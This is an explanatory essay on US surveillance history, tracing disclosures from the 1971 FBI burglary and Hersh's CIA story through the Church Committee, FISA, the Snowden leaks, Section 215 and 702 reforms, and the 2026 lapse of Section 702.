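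Other explanations remain possible. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises Penney's care but notes that he counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. Subtracting his figure for all Wikipedia traffic does not correct for that shift, because the figure covered every platform. *Wikipedia pageviews* puts the later fall in English desktop traffic at more than half. However, the move to phones was gradual and should have affected the comparison articles too.

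The timing also raises doubts. Wikipedia traffic generally falls in summer, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), and seasonal patterns are hard to estimate from only 32 months of data. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have temporarily raised interest in terrorism just before the break. This would have affected the terrorism articles far more than those on bridges and ports, so the comparison groups do not rule out this explanation.

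A dip in the summer of 2013 is still plausible, particularly since the Google study found a smaller dip in different data. The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Penney found no significant change in the trend with all 48 articles included, so the long decline depends on whether the Hamas article is counted. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of Wikipedia research, nevertheless presents the chilling effect as established.

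Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, looked for people taking steps to protect their privacy and found few. He tracked American searches on Microsoft's Bing from three weeks before the first stories about Snowden's leaks to 30 weeks after. The share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. By comparison, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born that July. Use of Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously, rose by up to 10% for a few weeks but remained tiny.

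Bing's users may not be typical, and Preibusch measured something different from Penney. Someone may avoid an article about dirty bombs without ever installing Tor. O'Neal (2015), reviewing research on surveillance since 2001 for the Brennan Center, concluded that knowing about surveillance consistently changes behaviour and that some groups had changed how they worked. A journalist with confidential sources has far more reason to adapt than most internet users, and such changes could easily go unnoticed in figures for the whole population.

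### How long the reaction lasts

Public attention is the first thing to fade after a leak. In the first days of Snowden's disclosures, only 27% of Americans very closely followed the story about government collection of phone records, a smaller share than followed news about the economy, and 35% did not follow it at all. Readership of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose 75% at first but returned to normal by the fifth week, even though the press kept writing about it.

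Disapproval lasts longer but depends on other news. In July 2013, Pew found that 47% worried more that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, while 35% worried more that they had not gone far enough to protect the country. By September 2014, little more than a year later, Islamic State fighters were killing American hostages, and 35% worried more about civil liberties while 50% worried more about protection.

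Opinion on narrower questions may have changed permanently. In 2011 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that Americans favoured letting the government read emails between people outside the United States without a warrant, by 47% to 30%. In 2021 they opposed it by 46% to 27%. Snowden's leak came between the two polls, but they cannot show how much of the change it caused, because over the same decade fear of terrorism declined and Republicans grew angry at the FBI over its investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

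There is little sign that leaks change votes. Richard Nixon won 49 states in November 1972, seventeen months after his government tried to suppress the Pentagon Papers, against an opponent who had promised to end the war. Mark Udall, one of the Senate's best-known critics of the NSA, lost his seat in 2014. Any single election depends on many things, and the Papers mostly embarrassed Nixon's predecessors. But surveillance divided each party, which made it a poor issue for either to campaign on, and most voters cared more about the economy. Congress still passed laws limiting surveillance after the leaks of 1974 and 2013, which suggests that legislators did not act mainly out of fear of losing elections.

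## From the 1974 exposure of CIA domestic spying to the Church Committee and FISA

The clearest example of a leak leading to lasting reform began with a burglary. On the night of 8 March 1971, eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took about 1,000 documents, according to WHYY's *After exposing FBI's agenda against left in '71, burglars leave the shadows*. They mailed a selection to reporters. Delco Today's *Burglars Break into FBI Office in Media* (2016) recounts that Betty Medsger of the *Washington Post* published the first article based on them two weeks later. In one memo, an official wanted agents to interview more activists to "enhance the paranoia endemic in these circles". The burglars, whom the FBI never caught, were outsiders, so the episode was closer to a hack than a leak.

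A routing slip among the papers carried the unexplained label "COINTELPRO—New Left". According to Patrick Eddington, a writer on surveillance, the NBC reporter Carl Stern noticed the slip in a Senate office in March 1972 and asked for the records behind it. He had to sue to get them, and received the first in December 1973. They showed that the FBI had been trying to disrupt political groups as well as watch them. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had formally closed the program within weeks of the burglary, apparently because he feared more exposure.

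Congress opened a full inquiry into the intelligence agencies only after a newspaper story about the CIA in December 1974, four months after the Watergate scandal forced President Nixon to resign. Neither of the earlier disclosures had led to one.

### Hersh's story and the "Family Jewels"

Hersh (1974) reported that the CIA had run a "massive, illegal domestic intelligence operation" against the antiwar movement. His article, *Huge C.I.A. Operation Reported in U.S. Against Antiwar Forces*, appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* on 22 December. He wrote that a special unit had kept files on at least 10,000 Americans, and that its agents had photographed demonstrators and its informants had joined antiwar groups. He also described break-ins, wiretaps and mail inspection going back to the 1950s. The 1947 law that set up the CIA denied it police powers and "internal security functions"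 inside the United States.

Hersh's unnamed sources included people with first-hand knowledge of the operation. When he took his findings to senior intelligence officials, they confirmed the basic facts but said the CIA had been looking only for foreign influence on the protesters. One source agreed that the operation had started that way but said it then "just grew and mushroomed internally". Hersh could not find out whether any president had approved it.

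The CIA had already compiled its own list of misdeeds. James Schlesinger, who was briefly its director in 1973, learned that it had helped two of the Watergate burglars, both former CIA officers, with other secret work for the White House. He ordered staff to report any past or present activities that might fall outside the agency's charter. *The CIA's Family Jewels* (Blanton, 2007) describes the resulting 693 pages of memos, informally called the "Family Jewels", which William Colby collected shortly before succeeding Schlesinger. On 31 December 1974, Colby briefed Justice Department officials on 18 items from the memos. These included surveillance of reporters, behaviour experiments on unwitting people, plots against foreign leaders, and files on more than 9,900 Americans connected with the antiwar movement, very close to the number Hersh had reported.

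In 1973, Colby had told Senator John Stennis and Representative Lucien Nedzi, who led the subcommittees that oversaw the CIA, about the agency's domestic activities. Neither made the matter public or visibly acted on it, which strengthened the case for a different kind of oversight. Colby had apparently told nobody in the Ford administration.

### Why the Rockefeller Commission did not contain the matter

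In early January 1975 President Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to examine the CIA's domestic activities. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi (2015), in *White House Efforts to Blunt 1975 Church Committee Investigation into CIA Abuses*, regard this as an attempt to keep the inquiry among people who would avoid sensitive subjects. Ford undermined that attempt when he told a group of newspaper editors that he wanted to keep investigators away from matters such as the CIA's part in assassination plots, which the press soon pursued.

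Rockefeller tried to leave assassinations out, but his commissioners outvoted him. The staff wrote 86 pages on the subject, and the White House removed all of them before the report appeared in June. The National Security Archive's *Gerald Ford White House Altered Rockefeller Commission Report* (2016) reproduces the White House's edits. Richard Cheney, then a deputy to Ford's chief of staff, supervised them. Where the commission had called an agency's actions "unlawful", the published text usually said the agency had exceeded its authority. Erwin Griswold, a commissioner who had argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, blamed the CIA's troubles partly on its pervasive secrecy, and the editors presented his personal comment as the view of the whole commission.

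The missing chapter on assassinations hurt the commission more than these edits did. Because few outsiders knew about the edits at the time, the edits cannot explain why the commission failed to settle the matter in 1975. The commission's public affairs director had warned that leaving out assassinations would look like a cover-up, and under pressure from reporters Ford promised to give the material to the Senate. By then both houses of Congress had begun their own inquiries, and the commission's files gave the senators a head start.

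### How the Church Committee worked

On 27 January 1975 the Senate voted 82–4 to create a committee to find out whether federal intelligence agencies had done anything "illegal, improper, or unethical". The committee had six Democrats and five Republicans, with Frank Church of Idaho as chairman. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the committee's staff reached 150. In 16 months they interviewed about 800 people and went through 110,000 documents.

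The Historical Office describes the committee's access to secret records as unprecedented, but that access was tightly controlled. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi found that Cheney decided which of the committee's requests to grant. Investigators could read some records only at the agency that held them, which officials called "fondling files", and often received a summary instead of the original. A White House lawyer proposed limiting briefings on covert operations to eight cases and giving them only to Church and the senior Republican, John Tower. The committee had to bargain for much of what it got, and it probably missed things.

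But the senators could publish what they obtained. The CIA's chief lawyer advised that Congress was constitutionally immune from the consequences of releasing classified information. On 31 October 1975 Ford asked the committee to keep its report on assassinations secret, but it refused. The full Senate debated the matter in a closed session on 20 November but did not vote to stop publication, and the report came out.

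Most hearings were private. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Related Commissions, Other Select or Special Committees and Special Reports* lists seven sets of public hearings between September and December 1975. At the first, Church displayed a CIA poison dart gun, according to *Church Committee Created*. The gun suited television, but the hearings also presented evidence of mail and telegram surveillance, which affected far more people.

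### What the committee found

Most of the figures below come from the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The MINARET figure comes from public testimony by NSA director Lew Allen.

| Program | Years | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| CIA mail opening | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters, and an index of almost 1.5 million names |
| FBI mail opening | 1940–1966 | At least 130,000 letters in eight cities |
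| SHAMROCK (NSA and its predecessors) | 1947–1975 | Millions of telegrams |
| MINARET (NSA) | 1967–1973 | About 1,650 Americans on a watch list |
| CHAOS (CIA) | 1967–1973 | Files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 groups |
| COINTELPRO (FBI) | 1956–1971 | More than 2,300 approved actions |

Hersh had uncovered Operation CHAOS. Under SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies secretly gave the government copies of messages sent to, from or through the United States. Under MINARET, the NSA searched intercepted international messages for names supplied by other agencies, many of which belonged to antiwar and civil rights activists.

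COINTELPRO went beyond spying. FBI staff wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They sent the leader of a Chicago street gang a letter saying that the Black Panthers, a militant black organisation, planned to kill him, hoping he would "take retaliatory action". They sent Martin Luther King a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself.

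Officials knew that opening mail was illegal. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI signed a document for President Nixon that acknowledged the practice was illegal, falsely stated that it had stopped, and proposed resuming it. CIA staff worried about the "flap potential" of exposure. The man who had run the FBI's intelligence division for ten years testified that he had never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful.

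The committee acknowledged that some of the agencies' targets were violent and that informants had helped prevent serious attacks. But the broadest programs produced little. Congress's auditors estimated that of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, only 1.3% led to a conviction, and about 2% gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or not. Convictions are an imperfect measure of intelligence work, but these investigations targeted people inside the country, where the FBI could have brought charges if it had found crimes.

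The separate report on assassinations found at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba between 1960 and 1965, and an effort to poison the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba. None of the five foreign leaders the committee studied died as a result of a plot that Americans began.

Church and Otis Pike, who led the House's inquiry, disagreed about who was to blame. Church had compared the CIA to a "rogue elephant", acting without orders. His committee's final report blamed no single party or president, and traced the abuses from Franklin Roosevelt's administration to the early 1970s. Pike came to reject Church's comparison and concluded that the CIA "never did anything the White House didn't want". The answer affected the remedy, since a president could not be expected to restrain agencies that were carrying out his wishes.

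### The counterattack

In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Greece, outside his home in Athens. An American magazine and an Athens newspaper had already identified him. The Church Committee had not named him, but its opponents blamed his death on the climate of exposure. The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability* describes a 600-member association of retired intelligence officers that had a 48-page guide with ready-made newspaper articles. Its claim that momentum for reform had almost stopped within three weeks goes too far, because the Senate created a permanent oversight committee five months after the killing. Still, public debate had shifted from the agencies' conduct to the danger of discussing it.

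The House inquiry had the most trouble. Its first committee collapsed in June 1975, when the *New York Times* revealed that its chairman, Nedzi, had known about the Family Jewels for two years. Under its second chairman, Pike, the inquiry looked mainly at what intelligence cost and how well it worked. *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* (Haines, 1998), an account by the CIA's own historian, describes constant fights over documents. In September, after Pike released part of a secret summary against the CIA's wishes, Ford cut the committee off from classified material. Two weeks later, Ford and the committee agreed as a compromise that he would have the last word on publication. Pike later maintained that this did not cover his final report.

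The committee gave the CIA about a day to review a 338-page draft and then voted 9–7 to publish. On 29 January 1976 the House voted 246–124 to withhold the report until the president certified that it would not harm intelligence work. Pike complained that the House had suppressed a document it had not read. The *New York Times* had already printed large parts of the report, and CBS reporter Daniel Schorr passed a copy to the *Village Voice*, a New York weekly, which published it in February. CBS suspended him. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Daniel Schorr Faces Charges for Leaking Pike Committee Report*, he refused to name his source, and a House committee voted 6–5 not to cite him for contempt.

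Soon afterwards, an article in The New York Review of Books observed that the intelligence agencies had benefited most from the leak, and suggested that reporters should be suspicious. MuckRock's *Thanks to the CIA, you can read the report* notes that Pike himself feared a CIA plot. Neither had proof, and the House never identified the source. The agencies did benefit, though. Haines thinks the committee's recommendations were sensible but that members overlooked them in the commotion. The House did not set up a permanent intelligence committee until July 1977.

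One of those recommendations was to punish people who expose intelligence officers. Congress did so in the Intelligence Identities Protection Act of 1982, its most direct legislative response to Welch's death. Insiders who reveal a covert agent's identity face the longest sentences. Outsiders who never had access to the secret can be imprisoned only for a "pattern of activities" meant to expose agents, and only if they had reason to believe it would harm American intelligence. Congress added this restriction to protect ordinary reporting. The law remains in force, and the former CIA officer John Kiriakou pleaded guilty under it in 2012.

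### Committees, orders and guidelines

The Senate voted 72–22 on 19 May 1976 to create the Select Committee on Intelligence. According to Kaiser (1978), in *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the committee was unusual because it combined jurisdiction over intelligence agencies with power over their legislation and budgets. An agency that misled the committee could lose funding for a program. The committee can also vote to disclose secrets. The president then has five days to object, and if he does, the Senate decides.

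A 1980 law required agencies to keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", but their members still depend on officials for that information. In January 1986, President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees learned of the sales only after a Lebanese magazine reported them that November.

Ford preferred to set limits by executive order rather than by law. His order of February 1976 forbade American officials to take part in political assassination and restricted what the CIA could do at home. Church's committee had wanted a law banning assassination that defined who was protected, and Church objected that a later president could undo Ford's order. President Carter replaced it in 1978, and Reagan replaced Carter's order in 1981 with Executive Order 12333. Much of the text changed, but the assassination ban survived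 both times. Executive Order 12333 does not define assassination, however, and presidents have read it to allow the killing of enemies in war or self-defence.

Edward Levi, Ford's attorney general, issued guidelines in 1976 that limited the FBI's domestic security investigations. Agents needed specific facts suggesting that a group was involved in violence and crime before they could open a full investigation, and the Justice Department had to review such cases every year. The FBI had more than 21,000 domestic security cases in 1973 and about 600 by September 1976. Most of that drop came before the guidelines took effect, which suggests that exposure and the inquiry had as much influence as the new rules.

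Later attorneys general could change Levi's guidelines for the FBI. William French Smith loosened them in 1983. Later that decade, a Senate inquiry criticised the FBI for a long investigation of people who opposed American policy in El Salvador. In 2008 Michael Mukasey let agents begin "assessments" of people and groups without any particular evidence of wrongdoing.

### FISA

In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Congress itself set the limit on foreign-intelligence wiretapping and gave judges the job of applying it. In 1972 the Supreme Court had ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap a purely domestic group, even for national security reasons, but had left open what it needed when foreign powers were involved. Until FISA, presidents had decided that for themselves. The act created a secret court of seven federal judges, chosen by the chief justice,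 to rule on such wiretaps.

To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government must ordinarily:

1. obtain the attorney general's approval for an application to the court;
2. show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and is using the telephone line or other facility in question;
3. have a senior official certify that the purpose is foreign intelligence and that normal methods would not obtain it;
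4. follow rules that limit what it keeps and shares about Americans.

An ordinary criminal wiretap requires probable cause of a crime. FISA's test is different, but for Americans it comes close. An American counts as a foreign power's agent mainly by knowingly taking part in spying that may break criminal law, or in sabotage or terrorism. A judge may not find that an American is an agent solely because of speech or protest that the First Amendment protects. That provision would have ruled out most of the antiwar activists on the MINARET list as targets. The original law let an order against an American run for 90 days before the government had to apply again.

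A passage in the 1968 wiretap law had left room for a president to claim a constitutional power to listen without a warrant. FISA repealed that passage and made the 1968 law and FISA itself the "exclusive means" of wiretapping inside the country. An official who deliberately wiretapped without authority under either law could face five years in prison, and the person overheard could sue.

Robert Bork, a former solicitor general, objected that FISA would draw judges into secret decisions that belonged to the executive. Civil libertarians worried about a court that heard only the government's side. The court's record gives their concern some support, since by 2000 it had approved more than 10,000 applications and refused almost none. Its defenders answer that government lawyers dropped or repaired weak requests before a judge saw them, but outsiders cannot check this. The law did at least require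 an official to put a name and a reason on paper for someone outside the agency, which nobody had done for the telegrams. It also had a large gap, since it left most of the NSA's collection abroad to executive orders.

### Retreat or settlement?

The historian Kathryn Olmsted argues in *Challenging the Secret Government* (1996) that Congress and the press drew back soon after Watergate. According to a review quoted by UNC Press, her publisher, she found that congressional leaders had little interest in pursuing the charges, that Ford's White House skilfully discredited the inquiries, and that the news media helped. Her account fits well with the suppression of the Pike report, the treatment of Schorr, and Congress's failure, after years of debate, to pass Church's largest proposal, a detailed legal charter for the intelligence agencies.

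The CIA's *Review The Last Honest Man Frank Church* takes nearly the opposite view, that the inquiries brought "a permanent change in public accountability". The CIA, which published the review in its own journal, has reason to think its abuses belong to the past, but there is also evidence for the claim. No one has shown that the NSA resumed wiretapping Americans at home without court orders before October 2001, 23 years after FISA became law.

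These views conflict less than they seem to. Olmsted is mostly describing the months from late 1975 to early 1976, when the investigators lost public support. The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee after that, and Congress passed FISA in 1978, when few people were still angry. She is right that the reformers got much less than they asked for, but her account makes the retreat sound complete, even though the reforms that became law proved hard to remove.

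In 2026, FISA still requires an individual court order to wiretap a person inside the United States. That requirement easily meets the test for lasting reform, though later laws have created large exceptions to it. The two committees also survive, but they mostly oversee agencies and do not themselves forbid anything. The assassination ban rests only on an executive order, but it was still in force when the National Security Archive reviewed it in 2016, and no president has announced its withdrawal since. Levi's guidelines lasted seven years in their original form. FISA's criminal penalties have had less effect than Congress intended, as no official has been charged for the warrantless wiretapping that began in 2001.

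## Surveillance law after the 2005 and 2013 disclosures

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly allowed the NSA to bypass FISA. The agency began intercepting the international calls and emails of people inside the United States without court orders when its staff believed that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. It also gathered telephone and internet records in bulk, mostly from people with no link to terrorism. The *New York Times* exposed the interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year, and Congress later legalised most of it. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's documents confirmed the bulk collection of call records, which Congress subsequently banned.

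### Legalising the 2005 program

Bush confirmed the interception within two days of the story. FISA made wiretapping a crime "except as authorized by statute", and Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress had passed such a statute in September 2001, when it authorised force against those behind the attacks. They reasoned that listening to an enemy is a normal part of war. But FISA already covered wartime, allowing wiretapping without court orders for only 15 days after Congress declared war. It is hard to believe that Congress had removed that limit without saying so. The lawyers also claimed that the Constitution gave the president this power whatever Congress said, and no appeals court ever ruled on that claim.

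A federal judge in Detroit held the NSA's warrantless wiretapping program illegal in August 2006. An appeals court threw the case out a year later for lack of standing, the requirement that people who challenge a program show that it has harmed them. The journalists, lawyers and scholars who had sued could not prove that the NSA had listened to them, because its targets were secret.

In January 2007 the administration announced that a FISA court judge had approved the interception, so the president would stop authorising it himself. Another judge soon insisted on narrower terms, and officials told Congress that they were losing intelligence. Their complaint was reasonable, because FISA dated from 1978 and by 2007 a message between two foreigners abroad might pass through an American cable or sit on an American company's server, where the government could need an individual court order to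 collect it.

Congress passed the Protect America Act in August 2007, just before its summer recess. It let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise surveillance "directed at" people believed to be abroad, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed little more than their procedures for choosing targets. The law expired in February 2008 while Congress argued about whether to protect telephone companies from lawsuits.

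The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 replaced the Protect America Act of 2007 and created Section 702. Each year officials write a certification setting out their procedures for choosing foreign targets, handling Americans' information and searching what they collect. If the FISA court approves it, the government can order American companies to hand over targets' communications for up to a year. No judge approves the individual targets. If an American writes to a target, the government may collect that message too.

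Unlike the program it replaced, Section 702 did not require a target to have any link to terrorism. Officials could target any foreigner abroad who was likely to have useful foreign intelligence. But the law required a court order to target an American overseas, where the attorney general's approval had previously been enough, and it barred the government from targeting a foreigner as a pretext for listening to an American.

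The new law gave immunity to the telephone companies, which faced about 40 lawsuits over the secret program. Judges had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that officials had assured the company in writing that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was lawful, even if that assurance was wrong. Supporters thought it unfair to punish companies for helping in an emergency and feared they would refuse next time. Opponents replied that the lawsuits were the best remaining chance of a ruling on the program. A judge dismissed the lawsuits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

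The 2005 leak forced the president to accept a statute and a yearly court review, but Congress wrote much of that statute the way the administration wanted. The *Times* story also made one telephone company uneasy, according to a draft history by the NSA's inspector general that Snowden later leaked. The company wanted a court order before it supplied more call records, and in May 2006 the FISA court secretly began issuing such orders under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

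### What Snowden's documents showed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA court for business records "relevant to" an investigation of terrorism or spying. The order the *Guardian* published on 5 June 2013 required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls daily for three months. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not names or conversations. The government argued that everyone's records were relevant because nobody could know in advance which ones would reveal a terrorist's contacts. Judges had renewed these orders for seven years before one of them wrote an opinion in August 2013 explaining why the law allowed them.

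NSA analysts had to begin each search of the database with a phone number that they reasonably suspected of a connection to a terrorist group. They could then look at every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one link further out. If each number has *n* contacts that no other number in the chain shares, three links reach *n* + *n*² + *n*³ numbers.

| Contacts per number | Numbers within one link | Within two links | Within three links |
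|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1,640 | 65,640 |
| 75 | 75 | 5,700 | 427,575 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,100 | 1,010,100 |

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's example assumed that each telephone number had 75 contacts. The NSA searched from about 300 numbers in 2012, so at that rate the results could have covered more than 120 million numbers within three links. The true figure was probably lower because friends and colleagues call many of the same people, although a single busy takeaway restaurant can connect thousands of strangers. Dropping the third link reduces the total in the 75-contact example by almost 99%, which is why a seemingly technical rule about links mattered.

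Documents declassified after the leak showed that the NSA had broken the rules for years. In early 2009 it was comparing incoming call records with an alert list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the required standard of suspicion. For several months, the FISA court responded by making the agency seek approval for each search, but the judges had depended on the NSA to report its own violations.

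Snowden's files also revealed how the NSA used Section 702. Under PRISM, it gave companies such as Google and Microsoft the email addresses or other identifiers of its targets and received the targets' messages. It also searched traffic on the main internet cables, which was harder to confine to foreigners. In a 2011 opinion, declassified in August 2013, the FISA court found that the cable collection took in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year and that the NSA's handling of them violated the Constitution. The agency changed its procedures, and the court approved the new ones within two months.

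In January 2014, the oversight board found that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection and recommended ending the program. Six months later it judged the core of Section 702 lawful and valuable, but wanted tighter rules for handling Americans' messages. Congress broadly followed these findings, ending bulk collection under Section 215 and keeping Section 702.

### How bulk collection ended

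The first attempt to restrict bulk collection under Section 215 came within seven weeks of the leak. On 24 July 2013 the House voted on an amendment by Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, and John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, that would have denied funds for it. Although the White House and the leaders of both parties in the House opposed the amendment, it failed by only 12 votes, 205 to 217, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favour.

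In January 2014, President Obama limited call-record searches to two links from a starting number, without new legislation. He also had the FISA court approve each starting number, except in emergencies. PPD-28, a directive he issued the same day, mainly concerned foreigners. It required agencies to protect foreigners' personal information and to use communications collected in bulk for only six purposes, such as countering espionage and terrorism. Later presidents could rewrite the directive. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), an executive order President Biden issued in October 2022 updated or replaced its protections and let people in certain countries seek review of complaints.

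The leak led the courts to consider whether the surveillance was legal. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Four months later the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could cite a published order covering its own calls.

A trial judge ruled against the ACLU in December 2013, holding that Congress had approved the NSA's phone-records program by renewing Section 215. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in *ACLU v. Clapper*, decided on 7 May 2015. The judges held that records of every call in the country could not all be "relevant" to an investigation in any ordinary sense, and that Congress could not have approved an interpretation that many of its members and the public did not know about. They left the constitutional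 question open and did not order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating what to do.

The Senate had blocked a reform bill the previous November, when it won 58 of the 60 votes it needed. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, now wanted to renew Section 215 unchanged. Neither his plan nor the reform bill passed before the deadline, so the provision lapsed for about a day. On 2 June the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 votes to 32, and Obama signed it that night.

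The law requires the government to base each demand for records on a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a telephone number, and forbids terms so broad that using them would amount to bulk collection. The same restriction covers two other powers that officials might otherwise have used to collect records in bulk. The law also lets the FISA court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and requires officials to review the court's significant opinions for release.

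The NSA stopped collecting call records in bulk at the end of November 2015, when a ban took effect. The ban is a lasting reform because it limits the agency's powers, judges enforce it, and it still applied eleven years later. It does not cover some other practices that people might call bulk surveillance. Collection abroad follows separate presidential rules, and agencies can buy some data about Americans from commercial brokers.

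### The replacement that the NSA abandoned

Under the 2015 act, telephone companies kept the call data, and the NSA could obtain a court order for the records of a suspected terrorist's number and everyone within two links of it. The agency still received more than 534 million records in 2017 based on 40 targets, although that total counted some calls more than once.

The companies sometimes sent records that the NSA had no right to receive, and its staff could not reliably separate them from the rest. In 2018 the agency deleted everything it had collected under the new system. The program was suspended in August 2019, according to ODNI. The oversight board later found that it had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information that the bureau did not already have.

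The legal authority for the NSA's call-records program, which the agency had already abandoned, expired on 15 March 2020, together with the broader version of Section 215. Snowden's disclosures had made these powers controversial, but most members of both houses were willing to renew parts of the law. The renewal collapsed in the House after President Trump threatened to veto it. He was angry that the FBI had wiretapped Carter Page, a former campaign adviser, although it had done so under a different part of FISA.

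The government can still use the broader version of Section 215 for investigations or offences that began before the deadline. ODNI counted three such orders in 2025. They produced 268,369 telephone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, so even a targeted order can reach many people.

### Section 702 and the FBI's searches

Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018 for six years with modest changes. By then the dispute had moved from collecting foreigners' messages to searching them for information about Americans. FBI staff can search their share of the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Officials defend this as examining information the government already holds lawfully, for example to find the victims of a foreign cyberattack. Critics answer that the FBI would have needed a warrant to obtain the same messages directly.

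The critics' case grew much stronger in May 2023, when officials released a FISA court opinion describing more than 278,000 improper FBI searches over several years, including searches for people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the January 2021 Capitol riot, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The searches angered both parties. They became public through official disclosure, which the 2015 act had encouraged, rather than another leak.

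In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant for most searches for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The House then passed a renewal by 273 to 147. Republican leaders had cut its planned term from five years to two to win over members of their own party, after Trump, then a candidate and again thinking of the Page case, urged them to "kill FISA".

The 2024 law wrote the FBI's internal restrictions into statute and largely ended searches made only to find evidence of ordinary crimes. It also expanded Section 702, notably to cover international drug trafficking. The FISA court refused the government's first application under that provision in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not properly reflect the stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April.

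FBI searches of Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) and ODNI. The 2025 figure, which The Record reported covers December 2024 to November 2025, is about 94% below the 2022 figure. ODNI credits technical controls, policy changes and staff caution about the new law. Much of the decline came before Congress acted. The FBI searches only a small part of the collection, covering about 3% of targets in 2025.

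Collection under Section 702 kept growing after Snowden's leak. The government reported about 89,000 targets in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025, almost four times as many.

### The lapse of 12 June 2026

The two-year term ran out in April 2026. Congress could not agree on a long renewal and passed two short extensions. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with tougher penalties for abuse and a requirement that the FBI explain its searches in writing (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). To attract reluctant Republicans, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached a ban on a government-issued digital dollar. McDaniel (2026) reported that the Senate's Republican leader had repeatedly called this unacceptable.

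Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official and political ally, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a collapse in Democratic support for the law. In the Senate, seven Republicans voted to block debate on a bipartisan deal, according to *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026). The House rejected the last extension on 11 June by 218 votes to 198. According to *Spy Power Extension Fails as Conservatives Demand Privacy Reforms* (McKinnon, 2026), 19 conservatives joined 199 Democrats in voting against it, for very different reasons. Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June.

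Surveillance under it did not stop. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a legal note of 22 June, explains why:

- The 2008 act contains a transition clause under which existing court orders, and the government's directives to companies, stay in force until their own expiry dates.
- The FISA court had approved a new one-year authorisation in March, before the law lapsed.
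- Companies that obey the directives keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can still hold those that refuse in contempt.

The Brennan Center dates the approval to 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until about the same date in 2027. The government won this argument after the Protect America Act lapsed in 2008, when Yahoo resisted a directive issued under it and the FISA court ruled that the directive still applied. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that some lawmakers feared companies would resist directives again, but that even privacy advocates expected such challenges to fail.

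To collect the same communications from American companies after March 2027, the government would generally have to apply for a separate order for each target under FISA's original rules. Preparing 350,000 such applications would be impractical. In June, Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked the administration to look for other methods and "if necessary" to draft an executive order filling the gap. An order authorising wiretapping inside the United States that FISA does not permit would revive the constitutional dispute of 2005.

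### The renewal fight in December 2026

In November the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters want to act before January, when Democrats take control of both houses. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. He quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who supports renewal and warns that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

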